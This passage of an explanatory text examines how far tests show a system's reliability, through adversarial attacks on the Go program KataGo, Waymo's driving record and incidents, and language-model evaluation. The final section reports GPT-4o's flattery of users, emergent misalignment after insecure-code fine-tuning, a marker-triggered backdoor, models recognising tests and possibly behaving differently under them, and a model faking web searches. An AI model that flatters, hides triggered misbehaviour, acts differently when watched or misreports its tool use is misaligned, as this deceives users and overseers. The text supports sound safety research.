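(The rows can't rank the defences, because each attacker is different. The "gift" attack gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.)

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker almost always lost once KataGo had 4,096 visits, and the attackers of the nine-round program won less often than the original attacker had against the undefended KataGo. But the attackers of KataGo in the table needed only 5% to 26% of the computing power used to train the program they beat. The attacker of the vision transformer had more training in total than the transformer, most of it from the original attack on KataGo.

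The nine-round version of KataGo had learned to beat all eight earlier attackers. The ninth attacker also used a cyclic group, with a smaller group of the attacker's own stones inside it. Humans find such variants about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo seems to have learned to counter each one without learning what they had in common. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play rather than the convolutional design, because the vision transformer had it too.

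One suggested defense is to train against a more varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of this idea in the fighting game Street Fighter. The researchers froze each trained player, then trained an opponent to exploit its weaknesses. Players trained by two-player methods, some of which use such populations, were mostly harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode. But human testers could beat some of them fairly consistently by defending and timing low kicks well.

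Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games from Wang and colleagues' attack, this cut what they call the attack probability from 70% to 24%. That is a large improvement, but only against an old attack. The original attacker's failure to win any of 400 games had seemed even stronger evidence of resistance, until the attacker was retrained.

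### What a search that finds nothing shows

Adversarial search means deliberately looking for inputs or opponents that make a system fail. It is a stronger test than sampling ordinary use because it can build on partial success. An attacker that loses less badly than before can use that result to choose what to try next, while a tester who samples ordinary games finds a rare position only by chance.

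Researchers can search for failures in other systems too. Vafa and colleagues' Othello network nearly always chose legal moves. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes searches for move sequences that would make models trained on game records choose an illegal move. Some of these searches succeeded, and training the models to reconstruct the board as well made almost no difference.

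A successful search proves that a flaw exists. An unsuccessful one is evidence against a flaw only to the extent that it would probably have found one. If p is the probability of a flaw before the search and d is the chance that the search would find an existing flaw, then

$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

With p = 0.5 and d = 0.8, the probability is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. If the search had only a 10% chance of finding the flaw, the probability would fall only from 0.5 to 0.47. A second search with an independent 80% chance would lower 0.17 to about 0.04, but a second search that fails whenever the first does would leave it at 0.17.

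Searches sometimes miss real weaknesses. In the nine-round experiment, the attackers in rounds five, six and eight did relatively badly, so the versions of KataGo they faced looked robust. The ninth attacker later beat all three versions. Tseng and colleagues concluded that those versions were no more robust than the last one and that the three earlier attackers had failed to train properly. If we count these as three misses in nine searches, d is about two-thirds, and an unsuccessful search would lower a 0.5 probability that a weakness exists to 0.25. This estimate is better than a guess, but nine related training runs are too few to make it precise.

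The original attacker's 400 losses are a more extreme case, because that attacker was no longer learning and had almost no chance of finding a new weakness. The losses showed that KataGo could now handle that attacker, but they showed very little about what another attacker could do.

The starting probability also depends on what counts as a flaw. No program can play Go perfectly, so KataGo certainly has some flaw, even if a search finds none. Tseng and colleagues use narrower standards. One is how much computing power it takes to train an attacker that wins reliably. Another is whether the program is "human-robust", which roughly means that a person of ordinary skill could never step in and reliably do much better. None of their defended programs was human-robust.

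AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from a Go analysis service, says that KataGo's new transformer networks misread complicated fights less often. That is evidence of better ordinary play. But every defence above failed, including a transformer, so it would be reasonable to start with a probability of 0.9 that a new attacker could beat these networks too. A search with d = 0.8 that found nothing would lower that probability only to 0.64.

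### Does it matter in ordinary use?

People who use KataGo to study their own games will rarely face an opponent trained to defeat it. The attacker's 97% win rate doesn't measure how often KataGo misjudges a position in those games. Estimating that requires a record of ordinary use, like the miles driverless cars have covered. This objection is right about frequency, and a developer who reported only the results of hostile tests would misrepresent most people's experience.

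It is less convincing as a reason to ignore the flaw. A program with privileged access to KataGo's network found the attack, but a human expert could soon carry it out without that access. Others then used it against several other Go programs. Earlier games were therefore a poor guide to games against people who had heard of the attack. Unlike storms, people change their behaviour when they can gain from a system's failure, as some users do when they look for ways around a chatbot's restrictions.

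The flaw may also be an extreme case of a more ordinary weakness. According to *Extra Networks*, a page on KataGo's site, neural networks in Go are already relatively weak in positions with very large groups or capturing races, where two groups each try to capture the other first. Such positions can arise even when the opponent is not trying to exploit the weakness.

When both played at 4,096 visits, the original KataGo beat the nine-round version 66% of the time. Whether the added protection is worth that loss of ordinary strength depends on the use. Someone who wants help with normal games might reasonably prefer the original, but it would be a bad choice for a tournament with prize money and opponents who know about cyclic groups.

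## Driverless cars and what a record of safe miles shows

People who rely on a system mostly want to know how often it fails in ordinary use. For driverless cars, companies and regulators usually measure this in failures per mile. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Statisticians can use a number like that to put an upper limit on the failure rate, provided future miles are like past ones.

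### The 3/n bound

Suppose a car fails on each mile with probability p, independently of every other mile. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large enough to make this chance less than 5%, a clean record would be a surprise, so we reject all such values. The largest p that we can't reject satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. So np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and

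$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A record of n clean miles therefore gives 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. (This isn't the same as a 95% probability that p is below it, which would also depend on a prior.)

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this to road deaths in a 2016 report for RAND, an American research institute. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would need to cover

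$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09/100{,}000{,}000} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12 and a half years. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

Waymo has now driven almost 275 million miles. At the 2013 rate for human drivers, we would expect about three deaths over that distance, and a fleet exactly as dangerous would have a 5% chance of having none. Waymo says it doesn't report deaths separately because it has too few miles to detect a difference. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths in 2013, so a fleet can gather good evidence about injuries much sooner.

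### A thousand miles out of 100 million

The 3/n bound assumes that future miles come from the same mix of conditions as past ones. Suppose one mile in 100,000 is on streets where the traffic lights have lost power. A clean record of 100 million miles bounds the overall failure rate at 3 in 100 million miles. But only about 1,000 of those miles are on such streets, so the bound there is 3 in 1,000. A car that failed on average once every 1,000 miles on such streets would still have a 37% chance of driving those 1,000 miles without a failure.

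A failure rate of up to 0.3% a mile on dark streets hardly matters while only one mile in 100,000 is dark. Those streets then add at most 3 failures per 100 million miles, which equals the overall limit. But if a blackout makes one mile in ten dark, they could add up to 0.03% per mile driven, 10,000 times as much. If the record contains no miles in some condition, it sets no limit on the failure rate there.

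### Waymo's record

Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and compares this with its own total, whoever was at fault. Its cars had about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, where it would have expected about 58 from human drivers. For crashes with any reported injury, the figures are:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
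| --- | --- | --- |
| All types | 1,024 | 183 |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 |

The table leaves out some smaller groups. Rear-end crashes fell by only about half, perhaps because a careful driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

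Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. It calculates the human rate from police reports and state mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It then weights that rate toward the districts where its cars drive most. The police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo's researchers published the method in peer-reviewed papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

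Waymo made this comparison itself, but from public data that others can check. The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). Other objections are that the human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. Waymo says it can't easily compare itself with sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It also cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so having newer cars probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

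Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. One gap is that crash statistics leave out other kinds of harm, such as a robotaxi blocking a fire engine without a collision. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

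These objections don't seem strong enough to explain away reductions this large. Injury crashes were also between 65% and 90% below the human rate in all five cities that Waymo analysed, which is some evidence that success carries over to new cities, though none of the five gets much snow.

Waymo argues that its cars can handle many of the difficult situations people meet in a lifetime of driving, because otherwise its crash rates would be higher. This is convincing for common difficulties, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, which a fleet driving millions of miles a week meets regularly. It is much less convincing for rare ones, because the cars could handle them badly without much effect on the overall crash rate.

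### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm this. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

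GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports that robotaxis stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times when traffic lights went out. People had to move about 60 cars by hand. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and firefighters on their way to the substation lost several minutes freeing another.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment and says they worked in smaller outages, but those outages were too small to reveal this problem. If remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute, 90 a minute cause no lasting backlog, while 110 a minute leave 600 cars waiting after an hour. The 3/n bound assumes that each mile is an independent trial, but these failures depended on what the rest of the fleet was doing. Even a million crossings by single cars would have given little evidence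 about thousands of cars requesting help at once.

Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about outages, so that they would cross dark intersections more decisively, and said it would improve its emergency procedures. A fair test of the update would need another large blackout. On 4 July 2026, dozens of its cars got stuck in San Francisco after a fireworks display, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some of the cars lost power and had to be towed. Heavy traffic caused this, so it isn't evidence that the update for dark signals failed, but it shows that the fleet could still get stuck when many cars met an unusual situation together.

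In the Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the engineer Philip Koopman says regulators should now require some proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Success in the next blackout would be weak evidence of that, because an earthquake could cut the power, block roads and break the connection to remote staff at the same time.

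### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stay stopped while a school bus flashes its red lights to let children on or off. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped for a bus and then drove past it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces this to a software release dated 20 August. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on.

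Miles driven with earlier releases did not reveal this behavior, because it began with the new release. Waymo's safety record combines miles from many releases because, the company explains, splitting them would leave too few for reliable statistics. That is a good reason to combine them when measuring the service's overall effect on safety, but the total is weaker evidence about the release on the road today.

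Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that, despite the update, Waymo had received at least four more violations in Austin, Texas, by late January. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an incident on 12 January in which a car stopped and sent a remote worker a query about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles.

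In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. The fix was therefore incomplete, but it may still have reduced the rate of incidents. The faulty release had been in wide use for only two months before the update, while the regulator's evaluation stayed open for almost a year after it. Even if the monthly number of incidents had fallen by three-quarters, ten school months after the update would have produced more incidents than the two months before it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total is hidden from the public, so outsiders can't calculate the rate. Waymo says it has had no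 citations since March.

### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

In spring 2026, severe weather flooded roads in San Antonio, and an empty Waymo car drove into the water. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads the software might slow for a flooded lane but not stop. Waymo sent its fleet an interim update and tightened its weather restrictions. In May it also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In mid-May, a permanent fix was still in development.

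Waymo's repair for closed freeway lanes clearly failed. Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (Motor1) reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven into closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times. Waymo stopped using freeways in May, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, and updated the software. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the company was ready to return to freeways at the end of July.

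On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered an active construction zone near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended freeway service elsewhere too. Waymo then issued two recalls, which cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The fix for closed lanes was still in development.

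The second recall concerns police officers and others directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions but something then briefly obstructed the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo finished the update for this recall on 6 November, so it is too early to tell whether it works.

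The 271.3 million miles offered little evidence about any of this. The comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, and Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to compare. The closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have raised Waymo's crash rate even if the comparison had included freeways.

A better record for this purpose would count closures instead of miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need to encounter about 3,000 closures without entering any to show with 95% confidence that it enters fewer than 1 in 1,000. Those closures would also have to vary as much in layout, signs and lighting as the ones the cars will meet later. Waymo plans to continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, who could intervene while it builds such a record.

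### Limiting the claim to an operating domain

When Waymo took its cars off freeways, it limited its safety claim to a narrower operational design domain, which for a car typically specifies areas, types of road, speeds and weather. The evidence supports the narrower claim better, because Waymo's cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles on surface streets and the company no longer needs to defend how they behave at freeway closures.

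A company can easily keep its cars out of Alaska, but keeping them out of a flood or a blackout is much harder, because either can begin around a car that is already driving. The car or its operators then have to recognise that the car has left its domain. In San Antonio, the software slowed the car for the water but didn't stop it.

The car also needs something safe to do next. Usually it stops, which is sensible for a single car on a quiet street, but during the San Francisco blackout, dozens of stopped cars were the problem. San Francisco now keeps robotaxis away from large events, so people enforce a limit that the cars might not recognise in time.

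A broadly described domain can also include conditions that the driving record barely covers. "Surface streets in San Francisco" includes those streets during a blackout, but a record of ordinary days is little evidence about how the cars will drive in one. Engineers can make the claim safer by listing exceptions, but they can list only the ones they have thought of.

Before a release goes into use, Waymo also prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Some of that evidence can come from simulation, which can present rare situations far more often than real roads do. In simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. If the simulated situations are realistic enough, they add evidence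 about conditions that the road record barely covers.

### Bayesian reliability and a change of conditions

Engineers can also combine a clean record with what they believed beforehand. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined this approach in 1993 for software that must almost never fail, such as an airliner's flight controls. If every failure rate seems equally plausible at first, the chance of m more clean miles after n clean ones is about

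$$\frac{n}{n+m}$$

After 100 million clean miles, the next 100 million have only an even chance of also being clean. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that testing alone can't establish the very low failure rates that people demand of such systems. Any further confidence has to come from other evidence, such as an analysis of the design.

Choosing a prior is hard, and a convenient choice can make the result look better than it should. Littlewood, Strigini and others therefore developed conservative Bayesian inference. It asks assessors only for the beliefs they can defend, then uses the least favourable prior that agrees with them. Suppose they have confidence θ that the system cannot fail at all, and no view about how bad it might be otherwise. The guaranteed chance of m more clean miles is then

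$$\min_q \; \frac{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-q)^{n+m}}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-q)^{n}}$$

where q is the failure rate if the system can fail. With θ = 0.5, the guaranteed chance is 83% for another n miles and 97% for another n/10. This supports expanding a service gradually, since each clean period justifies a somewhat longer one. "Cannot fail at all" is too much to believe about a car, so other versions ask only for confidence that the failure rate is below some small number.

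Both formulas assume that conditions don't change. Suppose the car enters a condition that its record doesn't include, and let θ be the assessors' confidence that it can't fail in either the old conditions or the new one. The least favourable prior gives all the remaining probability to a system that never fails in the old conditions and always fails in the new one, like Narrow in the earlier example. The guaranteed chance of success in the new condition is then θ, which is 50% here, however long the clean record is. To justify a higher figure, the assessors need trials in the new condition or a reason to think that the two failure rates are related.

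New software raises a similar problem, even if it is definitely better than the old. Littlewood, Strigini and two colleagues showed in 2020 that using the old system's reliability as the prior for its replacement can be too optimistic. Suppose the old software has an even chance of being perfect and otherwise fails every test. One pass proves that it is perfect. The new software has the same chance of being perfect but otherwise passes half its tests. One pass now leaves only a two-thirds chance that it is perfect, because an imperfect version can pass too. Waymo presumably expected its August 2025 release to be an improvement, but it wasn't even better in every respect.

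## Language models whose conduct in use differed from their conduct in tests

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model behind most of ChatGPT, and expected the new version to be an improvement. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter, says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

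### What the tests of GPT-4o measured

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released a sycophantic model update. The model had generally done well on sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety tests, which can block a release, dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's experts who talked to the model said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI set their unease aside because the users' reactions were positive.

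None of the release tests measured flattery. People at OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while, and some were researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research had not yet produced a test that a new version had to pass.

The A/B test used real people asking their own questions, so the model had already met something close to ordinary use. The problem was the measure, because users may well give a thumbs-up to a flattering answer as readily as to a helpful one. If so, even a thousand such ratings are weak evidence of which kind of model produced the answers. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, so OpenAI was testing the model partly on something it had trained the model to get. OpenAI thinks that this reward and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal,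 which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI says the release was the wrong decision and that it should have paid closer attention to its expert testers. That is probably right, but we know about the testers' unease because this release went wrong. OpenAI doesn't say how often they had felt the same about updates that turned out fine, so we can't judge from this one case how reliable such unease is.

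Afterwards OpenAI began adding tests for flattery to its release process. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when the A/B results looked good, that it would give more weight to hands-on testing, and that it would sometimes let volunteers try a model first. The flattery tests should catch a repeat, but they won't catch a kind of behaviour that nobody has thought to measure. OpenAI accepts that its tests will sometimes lag behind what it learns from use.

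### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Training a model on one task can also change its conduct on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues found an example by accident, which they published in February 2025 and, in another version, in *Nature* in 2026. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the answer contains an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but when the researchers asked it about other things, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazis or gave dangerous advice. They named this emergent misalignment, "misalignment" being conduct that goes against human values and intentions.

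According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model gave such answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) explains the difference. The researchers chose the eight questions behind the 20% figure afterwards because the answers were interesting, but they had fixed the larger set of 48 in advance. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to how widely the effect spreads, though neither figure measures how often it occurs in ordinary use.

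The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes two control models. One was fine-tuned on the same requests but with secure code. The other was fine-tuned on equally insecure code, but the user had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. Neither model showed the effect, so it didn't come from fine-tuning alone or from insecure code alone.

An ordinary safety test might well have missed this behavior. In one of its first tests, the team asked the model for a napalm recipe, and it refused. It refused harmful requests much more often than a "jailbroken" model, one fine-tuned to comply with them, yet it gave more malicious answers to harmless questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports the same pattern in later experiments, where a standard set of harmful requests produced no strong sign of a problem.

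In another variant, the code in the training examples was insecure only when the user's message began with a particular marker. Gilbert + Tobin's *When finetuning can open a Pandora's box of AI risk* gives the rate of misaligned answers without the marker as under 0.1%. With the marker, the model was strongly misaligned. This model is a deliberately built version of Narrow from the earlier example. A tester who didn't know about the marker could ask 1,000 questions and expect fewer than one misaligned answer.

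### How far the effect extends

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, had both complete 240 unfinished sentences, and compared the results. The effect appeared in GPT-4o. Only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both training runs, and three more showed it in one of the two. Larger models were generally more affected (a correlation of 0.67), but the correlation depends mainly on the few models with more than 200 billion parameters.

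The effect is more common with other training data. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, although this is less surprising because their sentences also concern harm and safety. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers at Imperial College London got malicious answers 40% of the time after training models on bad medical or financial advice.

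Schreiber and Goldstein blame overtraining for the misalignment. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task by step 8 of 40, before any measurable misalignment. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill, though never for medical advice. However, they counted misalignment as avoided if their own test showed no statistically significant difference. When they used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

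In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with other remedies. They tested each model on ordinary questions, then on similar questions that included a cue from the training data, such as a mention of fishing or a request to format the answer like code.

| Training | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | With a cue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o: 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless other recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
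| GPT-4o: 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |

The last row revises one of the original controls. A model trained on code requested for teaching had looked normal because nobody had asked it unrelated questions in a teaching context. The result depends on the model, because GPT-4o trained in the same way gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time when asked in that context.

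The remedies still did some good. In the third row, the harmless chats made misaligned answers rare even with the cue. The experiments are also small and artificial, as Dubiński and colleagues say. But a real developer's training data may contain a few bad examples among millions of good ones, and a tester who hasn't seen the bad ones is unlikely to guess which cue to try.

### Why narrow training has broad effects

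Researchers at OpenAI have suggested that a language model learns many personas from the text it first trains on, and that training on insecure code strengthens a malicious one. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises a related finding, that different kinds of bad training data push models towards a shared internal representation of misalignment. General misalignment fits the training data better than misalignment confined to the task, and it is more stable. If so, emergent misalignment results from inductive bias, because the learner tends towards "do harm generally" when "write insecure code" would also fit the 6,000 examples.

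In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule but did not find a model that fitted the data as well and behaved clearly better elsewhere. They also found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This is encouraging because it suggests that developers may be able to work out in advance where misalignment will appear.

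*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the cause is still contested and cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. *An Emergent Mirage* suggests that the effect may be brittle and superficial, since about 40 good examples were enough to realign one model. But a quick recovery on ordinary questions is weak evidence that the effect is completely gone, given what Dubiński and colleagues found after 10,000 harmless chats.

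### Forecasting rare failures

Even a model that behaves in use exactly as it did in its tests can surprise its developers, because it receives far more queries in use. A test may have a thousand queries, while the most popular models get billions a day. Under the 3/n bound, a thousand queries without a failure are still compatible with 3,000 failures in the next million.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query by measuring how likely it is to produce a failure. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query might get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. The chance of the harmful answer is the query's elicitation probability, p. Researchers can estimate it by sampling many answers, or calculate the chance of one particular answer from the model's probabilities for each word.

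Let Q(n) be the value of p that only one query in n reaches, which is roughly the highest value to expect among n queries. Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, says that the upper tails of most distributions take one of three forms. In the one they assume, the Gumbel form, the top score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of n:

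$$\psi_{\text{top}}(n) = \alpha + \beta \ln n$$

Converting back to probabilities gives

$$Q(n) = \exp\left(-e^{-\alpha}\, n^{-\beta}\right)$$

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Under the formula, every tenfold increase in n multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two-thirds. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1 in 60. So even when every query in a test looked safe, evaluators can use the results to predict that somebody will eventually find one that fails quite often.

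Small risks also accumulate over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tried the Gumbel method on queries seeking instructions for making dangerous substances. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold, so some of the misses must have been far larger. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous mistake, and the simpler method did so 72% of the time, against 34% for the Gumbel method.

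The method assumes that queries in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study cases where they don't, and they point out that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. The forecast may fail even when the distributions match. If one message in a million contains a marker like the one in Betley's experiment, a test of 1,000 messages will almost certainly include none. The ten highest scores will then all come from messages without the marker, and the line through them will carry no information about messages that have it. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts extended by a factor of a thousand at most, while going from a thousand queries to billions means a factor of a million or more.

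### Telling a test from real use

Language models can often tell whether a conversation is a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the user seemed to have a genuine need. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the scale used for the sepsis network, where guessing would score 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and the newest model in each of the three companies' model families scored higher than the older ones.

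These scores are somewhat uncertain. The real conversations came from public sources, which may not resemble any one company's traffic. The style of the model that wrote a transcript also affected the verdict, and all the judges tended to find Claude's transcripts more like real use. And a model asked outright probably recognises more than it would notice unprompted.

The contrast was much sharper with a company's own traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judge whether its own conversations were tests. It labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the conversations in each of six groups of ordinary tests, but only 5.38% of those with real ChatGPT users. Its judgements seemed to rest largely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

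This makes the test a different condition from use, even when the test question is one a user might ask. Looking like a test is a feature that nearly all the test conversations share and most real ones lack, like the red pixel in the corner of all of Aaronson and colleagues' training photographs. If a model's conduct depends on that feature, more tests of the same kind will not reveal the dependence. A model might behave better in a test because it is being tested, or worse because nothing it does there has real consequences.

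It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's conduct. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from acting differently because of it. It cites one study that found a gap in compliance of more than 1% in only five of 25 models, and another in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. By contrast, *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which reasoning about being tested reduced covert misbehaviour, and removing that reasoning could increase it. Recognising tests probably makes some models look better in tests than they are in use, but nobody has a general estimate of the size of this effect.

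*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open models it examined internally represent test prompts differently from real ones. As with the networks trained on orbits, this doesn't show that the models use that information.

A developer can also count how often a model mentions that it is being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares that rate in safety tests and in real traffic, and finds the two similar except in jailbreak tests. A large gap would suggest that the tests look artificial, but a small gap is less informative because, as the report acknowledges, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

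### Replaying past conversations

Developers can make tests look less artificial by building them from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took conversations between users and an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real traffic.

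The replays correctly predicted whether a problem would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate rose or fell at least 1.5-fold. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult messages that had caused misbehaviour before, was right in 7. The replays were less good at predicting the exact rate. For GPT-5.4, they were more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model in only 11 of 20 categories, and were no better on average. They did better where the rate had changed a lot, beating that assumption in 8 of 11 categories, and developers most need a forecast in those cases.

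Williams and colleagues' worst prediction concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2. Most of their large errors, including this one, seem to have come from differences between the replay software and the real service. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The users' messages were realistic enough, but an accurate test also had to reproduce the tools around the model.

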